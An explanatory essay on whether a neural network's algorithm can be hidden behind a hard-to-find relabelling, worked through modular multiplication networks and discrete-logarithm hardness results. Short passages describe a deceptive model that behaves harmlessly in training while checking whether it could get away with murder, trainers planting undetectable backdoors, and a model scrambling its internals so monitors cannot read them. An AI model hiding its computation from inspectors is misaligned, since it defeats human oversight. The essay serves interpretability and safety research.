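# Can a neural network's algorithm be hidden behind a change of coordinates that is too hard to find?

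## What would it mean to hide a network's algorithm behind a change of coordinates?

A neural network is a program that people train instead of writing line by line. Engineers choose its architecture, a stack of layers that each do simple arithmetic. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the outputs are right. A large model has billions of weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute between input and output, so they change with every input.

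Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as learning weights that implement "neural algorithms", which transform activations step by step. A network's mechanism is such an algorithm, understood as a structure inside the network and not only as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

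A network's outputs don't always show how it computes them. An interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, describes the standard worrying case, a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training the answer is always no, so the model behaves like a harmless one. Only its mechanism differs, and an inspector would like to find that difference before the answer becomes yes. An inspector here is someone who has the full weights and a feasible amount of computing time.

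### Why the coordinates matter

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The first step is already difficult, because the obvious parts are the units that engineers named, such as single neurons or whole layers, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers have recently returned to neurons anyway, and there is a mathematical reason to prefer them to some other units.

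Suppose a network keeps two facts about a text in its activations: a number *a*, which is 1 if the text is in French, and a number *b*, which is 1 if it contains computer code. Training could just as well have produced a network that stores *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* instead. A French recipe then appears as (1, 1) and an English page of code as (1, −1), and neither number has a simple meaning by itself. The information is all still there, and a later layer that needs *a* can take half the sum of the two stored numbers. The two networks behave identically on every input, but the second takes some work to interpret, and would take much more if it mixed thousands of numbers instead of two.

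This freedom exists in real architectures. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that rotating the whole stream leaves the network's function unchanged if the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the same point for an idealised class of networks and for any invertible linear change, including one that mixes all the original coordinates. Neurons allow less freedom because each one passes its own number through a nonlinear function separately. According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), this singles out the neuron coordinates by construction. The neurons can still be reordered without changing the network's function, but a general rotation would change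 it.

A relabelling is any such change of coordinates: a map that renames inputs, neurons, directions or internal states without losing information.

### An example modulo 7

Arithmetic modulo 7 keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so 2 × 6 = 12 becomes 5. This is the multiplication table for the six nonzero remainders:

| × | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
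| **2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **4** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **6** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each row holds the same six numbers in a different order, and most of the table would look scrambled to someone who didn't know where it came from. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from the exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again, so every nonzero remainder appears exactly once before the sequence repeats. A number with this property is called a primitive root. It gives each remainder a second name, which is the exponent that produces it. For example, 3² leaves remainder 2, so the new name for 2 is also 2, and 3³ leaves remainder 6, so the new name for 6 is 3.

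That new name is the discrete logarithm. In general, for a prime *p* and a primitive root *g*, the discrete logarithm of *x* is the exponent *y* for which *g* to the power *y* equals *x* modulo *p*. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so 2 × 6 = 5 turns into 2 + 3 = 5, and the remainder with exponent 5 is indeed 5. Sums above 5 wrap round by subtracting 6. For 4 × 5 the exponents are 4 and 5, their sum 9 wraps to 3, and 3³ leaves 6, as does 20. Here is the same table with its rows and columns in the order of the powers of 3:

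| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **6** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each row is now the row above it, shifted one place to the left. Replacing the remainders with their exponents turns the table into the addition table modulo 6.

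Both tables hold the same 36 facts, but the second can be described with six new names and the instruction "add". The saving grows with the prime. Modulo 113, there are 12,544 products but only 112 names to learn. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found a small trained network whose internals looked patternless until this relabelling made their order visible.

### The question stated formally

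A network is legible in a set of coordinates if it has a short explanation in those coordinates that an efficient algorithm can check against the network. To make the question precise, we need to specify a set of weights, the allowed changes of coordinates and a test of legibility. The network's algorithm is hidden if some allowed change of coordinates makes the network pass the test, but no efficient algorithm can find such a change from the weights.

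Each part of this definition involves a choice. The class of relabellings must be limited, because a map that sent every input straight to its answer would make any network trivially simple by leaving it nothing to do. The test is open to dispute, since interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). An efficient checker can also accept explanations that no human could follow. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of alignment, considers explanations of a single behaviour of GPT-3 that might run to 175 billion parameters, as long as the model itself. These can still count as explanations there, and finding one that a human can follow is probably much harder.

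No single network can meet the condition "no efficient algorithm", because there is always a fast algorithm that has the right answer for that network written into it and prints it. The definition therefore has to cover a family of networks of growing size, with a rule for drawing one at random, and require that no efficient algorithm succeeds on a fair share of them.

ARC points out that once the checker is in place, finding an explanation becomes a well-posed search problem. ARC thought it plausible that this search would take no more computation than finding and running the model, so that one could learn the explanation alongside the model. It offered no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, but knew of no compelling counterexample. A hidden mechanism would be very close to a counterexample, at least for an inspector who arrives after training and sees only the weights.

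A computation can depend on a structure that it never displays. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from ordinary mathematics. A determinant, a single number computed from a grid of numbers, can show that two groups of items pair off completely, without the calculation ever producing the pairing. Similarly, a structure could influence a network's output and still escape detection, a possibility the essay calls "kind of weird".

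### Three ways to find nothing

An inspector who searches a network's weights may find nothing for any of three different reasons, and discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them.

The inspector may know exactly which relabelling to use but be unable to carry it out. Discrete logarithms for large primes are an example. The definition fits on one line, and for the prime 7 one can list all the powers in a few seconds. For a prime with hundreds of digits, the list would not fit in the universe, and no published method for ordinary computers computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time (defined below).

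The relabelling may instead be easy to apply with a secret piece of information, called the key, and hard to discover without it. If a layer's 1,000 neurons are shuffled, the key is a list of where each one belongs. The list undoes the shuffle in a thousand moves, while the number of possible shuffles has 2,568 digits. But a key gives secrecy only if it is hard to find, and the number of possible shuffles doesn't prove that. A sorting program finds the right order among just as many possibilities without trying them one by one. Some cloud services shuffle a model's internal states to protect users' privacy, but *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) reports that attackers have reversed such shuffles with near-perfect accuracy.

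Finally, a network may have no short description at all. For example, it might have memorised the results of a million coin flips. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible sequences of flips, so almost every sequence has no description much shorter than itself, and relabelling the neurons will not create one. Such a network is unreadable but hides nothing, because hiding requires a readable form that exists but is too hard to find, as with the hard-to-compute logarithm and the secret key. An inspector who has failed to find a pattern cannot easily tell whether one is hidden or none exists, so the failure is poor evidence that anything is hidden.

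### What "hard" means here

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, an algorithm whose steps grow as the cube of the size takes about a million steps, while one whose steps double with each unit of size takes about 2 to the power 100, a number with 31 digits. They call a problem computationally hard if they believe no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

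A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, which may be rare and strange, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances drawn at random. Someone who wants to hide a mechanism needs average-case hardness, because knowing that a hard instance exists doesn't help without a way to produce one. People also misread worst-case results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem that, under assumptions from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn a certain class of simple two-layer networks, whatever form its answer takes, but warns that practical networks may still be learnable, since real data may have structure that the cryptographic construction lacks.

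A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Raising *g* to a power modulo a large prime is a standard candidate, and inverting it means computing a discrete logarithm.

Distinguishing advantage measures how well a test can tell whether a network has a planted structure, which is easier than finding the structure. It is the difference between how often the test flags networks with a planted structure and how often it flags networks without one. If it flags 52% of the first group and 50% of the second, its advantage is 0.02. Blind guessing has an advantage of zero. The strongest form of hiding leaves every efficient test with an advantage too close to zero to be useful in practice.

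All of this hardness is conjecture, and the best-known open question behind it is P versus NP. As *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) explains, the issue is whether a computer can quickly solve any problem for which it can quickly verify a proposed answer. Finding a relabelling is a problem of this kind, because the definition requires an efficient way to check one. If P equalled NP, any relabelling short enough to write down and quick to check would also be quick to find. A proof that even one family of networks hides its mechanism in this way would therefore settle P versus NP, which has been open since it was posed in 1971. Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that hiding works, because every method of hiding could still be breakable on typical instances.

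Most experts believe that they do differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts the probability at 96% (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), having lowered it slightly when a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted. Many other results had relied on this hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of short true-or-false constraints, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October 2026, a day after OpenAI announced its own refutation. Neither algorithm makes 3-SAT easy. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

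Other assumptions have weakened in ways that matter sooner. In July 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) stated that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and were not expected to. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Lattice problems, which concern short vectors in high-dimensional grids and underlie much of the work on backdoors, have weakened less so far. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers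 on any mainstream lattice system. The strength of any claim that a mechanism is hidden therefore depends on the particular assumption behind it.

### Who would do the hiding

Hiding an algorithm is easiest for a malicious trainer, who controls the training, picks a key in advance and builds the network around it, using any technique from cryptography. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies this case, with a construction that relies on the hardness of lattice problems. The trainer can keep the key separate from the network, so an inspector may have every weight and still not have the key.

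The model itself might hide its algorithm, for instance if a capable model influenced its own training or scrambled its intermediate results so that monitors could not read them. Unlike the trainer, though, the model needs a step that unscrambles these results before it can use them, and the inspector can see that step in the weights. The hiding works only if the inspector cannot understand that step. Making a program unreadable in this way is roughly the aim of program obfuscation, including indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

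Ordinary training might also settle on a mechanism whose revealing coordinates are too hard to find, without anyone intending it. Nguyen's network is a similar but harmless case. It came to rely on discrete logarithms because they solved the task, and anyone can undo the relabelling by listing just 112 powers. It is much less clear whether training could produce a relabelling that is hard to find. Cryptographic behaviour almost always comes from careful, deliberate design, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out, and looser constructions almost always turn out to be insecure. But the hardness in that work comes from a kind of random matrix that machine learning already uses to compress data, and which was not invented for secrecy. The efficiency of training is also little reason to rule out the possibility, because an efficient process can be hard to reverse,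 as multiplying two large primes is.

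## Has a trained network looked unreadable until its inputs were relabelled?

Yes, this happened with networks trained to multiply modulo a prime. The example is small enough to follow in full, and it is easiest to understand by starting with networks that add.

### How a network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on the rest, which it started answering correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

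Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights. Imagine a clock face with 113 hours. To add 20 to 100, start with the hand at 100 and turn it 20 hours further. It passes the top and stops at 7, which is the right remainder. The network uses several such clocks that run at different speeds. On the clock with frequency *k*, adding 1 turns the hand by *k*/113 of a full circle. If *w* stands for that angle, the computation has four steps:

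1. The embedding, a table with one row of weights for each number, supplies cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for the first input and cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the second. These are the positions of two clock hands.
2. The middle layers combine them into the position of the sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
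3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores from all its clocks and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The second step needs products, but a neuron only applies a fixed function to a weighted sum. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got round this by writing weights by hand for neurons that square their input. Squaring cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) produces the desired term cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and several unwanted ones. If each neuron's waves start at a different point, the unwanted terms cancel across neurons while the desired ones add up. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that trained networks arrange their neurons in much the same way and described the result as a majority vote.

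The fourth step needs several clocks because a single clock barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its neighbour on the dial, which scores 0.998. Nanda's network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

A Fourier transform splits a function into waves and measures how much of each frequency it contains. For this network, the transform gives a few tall peaks and almost nothing else. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by deleting parts of the output. The network's error became much larger when they deleted any of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

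### Multiplication seemed to need every frequency

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of analysis to addition and other operations modulo 97. Addition again gave a spectrum with a few peaks. Multiplication gave a flat spectrum that "employs all the frequencies equally", with more cosine than sine. Furuta and colleagues did not try to write out the algorithm.

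In another experiment, they took a transformer that had learned addition, froze its middle layers, and trained only a new embedding and output table on multiplication. It learned faster than a network trained from scratch. When they instead kept the embedding from addition and retrained the rest, learning got worse. They concluded that multiplication needs its own representation of the numbers but that the algorithm might transfer. We would expect this if multiplication were addition with the numbers relabelled.

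Gromov reported in 2023 that networks can learn modular multiplication, but failed to find a formula for the weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), by Doshi, He and colleagues including Gromov, gave one. In the formula for addition, a neuron's weight for the number *i* is a cosine wave in *i*. For multiplication, it is a cosine wave in the discrete logarithm of *i*, with *p* − 1 in place of *p* because only the nonzero remainders have logarithms. The team also trained networks modulo 97. After they sorted the weights by discrete logarithm, a Fourier transform showed that the neurons were periodic.

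Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, saw the same thing a month later when working modulo 61. They studied feature matrices, which record how strongly a trained model relates each pair of input numbers. For addition, the matrices had visible diagonal stripes. For multiplication, the structure was "not at all obvious" until they reordered the rows and columns by discrete logarithm. The stripes then appeared, as they do in the reordered multiplication table modulo 7. This happened both in neural networks and in kernel machines, a different kind of model trained without gradient descent.

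They also checked that the stripes matter for learning. They mixed the inputs in advance with a random matrix with this striped form (in exponent order, for multiplication) and trained networks on 17.5% of the pairs. These networks reached perfect accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

### The Discrete-Log Clock

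So Nguyen was not the first to reorder a multiplication network by exponent. What the 2026 paper adds is a direct comparison with addition. Nguyen copied the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues, changed the task to multiplication modulo 113, and left out zero, which has no logarithm. The network trained on 30% of the pairs, memorised them by about pass 500, and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then took the Fourier transform of the same weights and activations twice, with the numbers in their usual order and in order of their exponents to the base 3:

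| Measure | Usual order | Exponent order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies that stand out | none | 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency has all the strength. There are 56 frequencies, so a spectrum with an effective number of 52.7 is almost as spread out as possible.

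Nguyen concludes that the network runs the addition algorithm on exponents, and calls this the Discrete-Log Clock. When the network multiplies 5 by 7, the embedding places them on the dials at their exponents, 83 and 8. The middle layers turn the hands to their sum, 91, and the output weights favour the number whose exponent is 91, which is 35. The network never calculates a logarithm, because training has put the right values in each number's row of the embedding.

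A wave of frequency 56 alternates between +1 and −1 as the exponent increases, so it indicates whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113. The exponents of a number and its negative are 56 apart, so frequencies 2, 8 and 56 each give the two numbers the same value. Of the four frequencies, only 47 distinguishes the right answer, 35, from 78, which is −35 modulo 113.

### Why a simple wave looks like noise

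Consecutive numbers usually have exponents that are far apart. The exponents of 1 to 7 are 0, 12, 1, 24, 83, 13 and 8. A cosine wave of frequency 2 falls smoothly over the exponents 0 to 6, with values 1.00, 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.78. The same wave has values 1.00, 0.22, 0.99, −0.90, −0.99, 0.11 and 0.62 at the exponents of the numbers 1 to 7.

One might still expect the ordinary Fourier transform to find some trace of the pattern, perhaps a few frequencies that are stronger than the rest. It finds none, and the proof is short. Let χ(*a*) be a wave in the exponent of *a*, written as a complex number of length 1 so that it holds the cosine and the sine together. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents, so χ(*ab*) = χ(*a*)χ(*b*). The amount of the ordinary frequency *m* in this wave is the size of the sum

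*S*(*m*) = Σ χ(*a*) e^(−2πi*ma*/*p*), taken over *a* = 1, …, *p* − 1.

Suppose *m* is not zero, and write *b* for *ma*. As *a* runs through the nonzero remainders, so does *b*, in some order. Since χ(*a*) = χ(*b*)/χ(*m*), the sum becomes *S*(*m*) = *S*(1)/χ(*m*). Dividing by χ(*m*), which has length 1, doesn't change the size, so |*S*(*m*)| is the same for every nonzero *m*. A single pure wave in the exponent therefore contains every nonzero ordinary frequency in equal amounts. (*S*(1) is called a Gauss sum, and its size is the square root of *p*.) The pattern survives only in the phases, the points at which the ordinary waves start, which a plot of strengths leaves out.

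This explains why Furuta and colleagues saw all the frequencies "equally", and it may also explain their surplus of cosines. An exponent wave of even frequency has the same value at *a* and −*a*, so it is made of cosines alone, while odd frequencies give only sines. A network that relied mostly on even frequencies, as Nguyen's does, would show more cosines than sines. The argument holds only approximately for Nguyen's own comparison, where the ordinary waves have period 112 instead of 113, but a Gini coefficient of 0.07 still indicates a nearly flat spectrum.

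An untrained, random embedding also has a nearly flat spectrum, so with the inputs in their usual order, this plot looks almost the same for a network that has mastered multiplication as for an untrained one.

The unhelpful order is a problem only for the human reader. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes before 5, so multiplication is not especially hard to learn. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer with well-chosen settings learned multiplication in 69% of the time it needed for addition.

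### How good is the evidence?

Nguyen's workshop paper has a single author, and its detailed results come from one network. It covers the follow-up experiments in only a few sentences. For each of ten primes from 59 to 113, the spectrum was sparse in exponent order, with four to seven key frequencies. Across several random seeds (different random starting weights) at 113, about 80% of networks showed the mechanism, with Gini coefficients from 0.45 to 0.61. Nguyen calls the mechanism "universal", which overstates these results, and doesn't describe what the other 20% of networks did.

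Nguyen also does not report any deletion tests like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the evidence that the network uses these frequencies is indirect. Deleting frequency 47 would be a sharp test because, if the explanation is right, the network should then start to confuse each answer with its negative.

Nguyen also acknowledges that the algorithm may not be the only one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that earlier work had found that, even for addition alone, changing the training settings changes the circuits. Simple networks with one hidden layer also used nearly every available frequency, while transformers used only a few.

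That last finding makes the word "dense" ambiguous. The formula of Doshi and colleagues also uses all frequencies, but in exponent order and with one per neuron, so each neuron is still simple. Nguyen treats this as the same density that Furuta and colleagues saw, and writes that both teams used the ordinary Fourier transform. This is wrong for Doshi and colleagues, who reordered the weights first. The finding also means that a sparse embedding is not a reliable sign of a legible network. The change from 0 to 496 single-frequency neurons is the more convincing result.

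Nguyen had almost no freedom to search through relabellings for one that happened to make the network look tidy. There are 48 primitive roots modulo 113, but switching from one to another multiplies every exponent by a constant, which only renames the frequencies and leaves the sparsity unchanged.

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) supplies the missing control. It trained 60 two-layer transformers to multiply modulo 59, 97 or 113, and read the same activations in exponent order, in the usual order and in 20 random orders. For each order, it recorded when enough neurons first shared a frequency to cross a threshold. Exponent order crossed it first in all 60 networks. The usual order did only slightly better than a random one. In 9 of the 20 networks trained modulo 97, the usual order never stayed above the threshold for 500 training steps, although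 all of them had learned to multiply.

Part of this lead comes from the measure, which gives even untrained networks higher scores in exponent order. With that corrected, exponent order still scored highest in at least 16 of 20 networks at each prime. A wrong order still leaves some structure visible. On an artificial layer in which every neuron had the same frequency, the score was 1.00 in exponent order and typically 0.35 in the usual order. Sivasankar withdrew the causal and predictive claims of an earlier version, leaving a narrower result about how much the choice of order affects what an inspector sees.

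### What it took to find the right order

Computing the exponents was easy, but thinking to use them was harder, and group theory helped with that. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members and can always be undone. The nonzero remainders modulo a prime form a group under multiplication. By a textbook theorem, this group is cyclic, which here means that a primitive root always exists. Three months before Nguyen's paper, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) pointed out that multiplication modulo 113 therefore allows the same Fourier analysis as addition.

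Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had already extended the clock mechanism to groups in general. They used representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. For a cyclic group, the basic representations are rotations, one for each frequency, and the clock mechanism is a special case. In networks trained on seven groups, including the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the embedding stored these matrices and the middle layer multiplied them. The representations a network used varied with the random seed. An inspector who knows the group can therefore predict the possible coordinates, but not which ones a given network will use.

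Even without group theory, an inspector might have recovered the order from the weights. If the embedding stores the cosine and sine of frequency 47, the 112 numbers lie around a circle in the right two-dimensional view of it. Because 47 and 112 have no common factor, each number has its own place on the circle, and their order around it is also a discrete logarithm, to a different base. Noise could swap some neighbours, but the overall order should be visible. The relabelling was therefore unfamiliar, but it was not secret, because the network's embedding contained a copy of it.

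Doshi and colleagues have a similar hypothesis about other modular tasks. They think a two-layer network can fully learn an operation on two numbers if the operation amounts to renaming each input, adding, and renaming the result (a renaming may merge several numbers into one, as squaring does). They haven't proved this, but in their experiments networks did clearly worse on operations outside this class.

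Sometimes no single relabelling is enough. When the modulus is not prime, some products lose information: modulo 15, 3 × 5 and 6 × 5 both leave 0, so multiplication by 5 cannot be undone. Parts of the multiplication table still behave like a clock. The nonzero multiples of 3 form the cycle 3, 9, 12, 6, in which each number is 3 times the one before. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers trained on such moduli organise their embeddings around these parts, and that waves defined separately within each part explain a large fraction of the output. An inspector of such a network needs several relabellings and a rule for when each applies. Chen and colleagues could work these out from the algebra of the task because they had chosen the task themselves.

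## What if the relabelling is a discrete logarithm too large to compute?

Nguyen's relabelling was easy to undo because the prime, 113, was small. With a 600-digit prime, the same kind of relabelling exists, but nobody can list all the exponents. It seems possible to hide an algorithm this way, by choosing a computation that is simple in terms of exponents and showing the inspector only the ordinary numbers.

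Computing a number from its exponent stays easy at any size. To raise 3 to the power 13 modulo 113, we square repeatedly to get 3¹ = 3, 3² = 9, 3⁴ = 81 and 3⁸ = 7, then multiply the three powers whose exponents add up to 13. The product of 3, 81 and 7 has remainder 6 when divided by 113. An exponent with 2,048 binary digits (bits) takes about 2,000 squarings and at most as many multiplications.

### Labels that look random

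Liu, Arunachalam and Temme (2020), in *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning*, built a learning problem on this difference. Imagine the numbers from 1 to *p* − 1 arranged round a circle in the order of their exponents. Cut the circle in half at a secret position *s*, and label the numbers on one side +1 and those on the other side −1. As a formula:

*f*ₛ(*x*) = +1 if the discrete logarithm of *x* lies between *s* and *s* + (*p* − 3)/2, and −1 otherwise.

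The exponents run from 0 to *p* − 2 and then start again at 0, so this range contains exactly half of them. Modulo 113, with powers of 3 and *s* = 1, the numbers 1 to 10 have the labels −, +, +, +, −, +, +, +, +, −. In exponent order, starting from exponent 1, the labels are 56 pluses followed by 56 minuses. A learner who knew the exponents would only have to find the two places where the label changes.

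Liu and colleagues proved that if discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers, no efficient algorithm that sees only the ordinary numbers and their labels can learn to predict the labels of new numbers with an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/poly(*n*). Here *n* is the number of bits in the prime, and poly(*n*) is any fixed power of *n*. With a 2,048-bit prime, even 1/2 + 1/*n* is only 50.05%. The theorem covers every efficient learning method, including gradient descent on any neural network. For large primes, a network could memorise its training examples, but its accuracy on other numbers would stay close to 50%.

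More examples would not help, because an algorithm could generate them itself without computing any logarithms. Anyone who has chosen *s* can pick a random exponent *y*, compute *x* = *g*^*y*, and use *y* to determine the label. The same method makes the task easy to grade, because an examiner can generate labelled test numbers, give a learner the numbers alone, and compare its answers with the labels.

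### From one bit to the whole logarithm

The proof relies on a 1984 result by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali about the logarithm's leading bit, which here means whether the exponent is in the lower or upper half of its range. They showed that predicting this bit slightly better than chance is as hard as computing the whole logarithm.

A classifier for the labels can predict this bit. Multiplying *x* by *g*^*s* moves its exponent *s* places round the circle, which takes the lower half exactly onto the part labelled +1. Running the classifier on *x* times *g*^*s* therefore predicts which half the exponent of *x* is in.

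With a reliable test for the half, one can recover the logarithm like this:

1. Find out whether the exponent is even or odd by raising the number to the power (*p* − 1)/2. The result is 1 for even exponents and −1 for odd ones. If the exponent is odd, divide the number by *g* to make it even.
2. Take a square root, which halves the exponent. There are two square roots, with exponents (*p* − 1)/2 apart, so one is in the lower half and the other in the upper half.
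3. Use the test to pick the root in the lower half, and repeat from step 1 until the number is 1.

For the number 5 modulo 113, the exponent goes from 83 to 82, 41, 40, 20, 10, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Whoever carries out the procedure sees the numbers but not their exponents. But the answers in step 1 are odd, odd, even, even, odd, even, odd. With odd as 1 and even as 0, these are the binary digits of 83, starting from the last.

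If a classifier is right only slightly more than half the time, one can multiply the number by many random powers of *g*, classify each product, correct each answer for the known shift, and take a majority vote. A shift can carry the exponent across the boundary between the halves, which makes the corrected answer unreliable. To make such crossings rare, Blum and Micali first narrow the exponent down to a short stretch of the circle. There are few enough stretches to try them all, and raising *g* to each resulting exponent shows whether it is right.

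Random shifts also provide the average-case hardness that hiding needs. Suppose an algorithm could find the logarithms of 1% of the numbers modulo some prime. Given any other number, one could multiply it by random powers of *g* until the algorithm succeeded, which would take about 100 attempts, and then subtract the shift from the result. So if any logarithms modulo a given prime are hard to find, most are.

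Whether the standard assumption is enough for the theorem depends on how the prime is chosen. Liu and colleagues fix it in advance. Gyurik and Dunjko (2024), in *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners*, could not prove the result for a fixed prime at each size from Blum and Micali's assumption. That assumption concerns most primes, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm designed for one particular prime. They repaired the result in two ways. One was to assume that discrete logarithms remain hard to compute for some fixed sequence of primes. The other was to let the prime vary and have some of the examples reveal it to the learner. Someone hiding a structure could get a similar benefit by drawing a new prime each time.

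### The parts of a logarithm that anyone can compute

The problem would have been easy if Liu and colleagues had labelled the numbers by whether their exponents were even or odd, because step 1 of the procedure determines this with a single exponentiation. Parts of an exponent can therefore be easy to compute even when the whole exponent is infeasible to compute.

How much information about the exponent leaks depends on the factors of *p* − 1. For *p* = 113, 112 = 16 × 7. Raising a number to the power 16 preserves only its exponent's remainder modulo 7, and raising it to the power 7 preserves only the remainder modulo 16. To find which power of 3 equals 5 modulo 113, we can compare 5¹⁶ = 30 with the powers of 3¹⁶ = 49. The sixth power of 49 is 30, so the exponent leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Likewise, 5⁷ = 42 is the third power of 3⁷ = 40, so the exponent leaves remainder 3 when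 divided by 16. The only exponent below 112 with both remainders is 83.

Stephen Pohlig and Martin Hellman published this method in 1978. It works even for enormous primes, as long as *p* − 1 has only small prime factors. Hiding the relabelling therefore requires a prime *p* for which *p* − 1 has a very large prime factor. Cryptographers often choose *p* so that (*p* − 1)/2 is prime, in which case the method reveals only whether the logarithm is even or odd.

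In a network that used exponents, these leaks would correspond to particular waves. The wave of frequency 56 in Nguyen's network alternates between even and odd exponents, and an inspector could compute the corresponding wave for a prime of any size. If 7 divides *p* − 1, the waves that repeat every seven exponents are also easy to compute. A wave that goes round the circle once is hard to compute, because it would reveal which half of the circle the exponent is in.

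### Could a network hide this way?

The difficulty of computing discrete logarithms is supposed to hide the mechanism, but it also prevents a small network from carrying the mechanism out. If a small network could read the digits of *x* and always output the right label, Blum and Micali's procedure could use about 2,000 runs of it to compute a discrete logarithm modulo a 2,048-bit prime. That would contradict the assumption that discrete logarithms can't be computed quickly. And if such a network did exist, an inspector with its weights could run it to find the exponents needed to understand it.

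Even if no efficient algorithm computes discrete logarithms, there might exist a network whose weights compute them for one particular prime, though no efficient procedure could find those weights. Gyurik and Dunjko note that nobody knows whether small circuits for discrete logarithms exist, but they report a widespread belief that stored advice of moderate size would not help much.

So Liu and colleagues' construction hides a pattern in data, but there is no feasible network whose mechanism it could hide. Gyurik and Dunjko write that the difficulty lies mostly in "evaluating" the rule rather than identifying it. The rule's only secret, *s*, is easy to estimate once the exponents are known.

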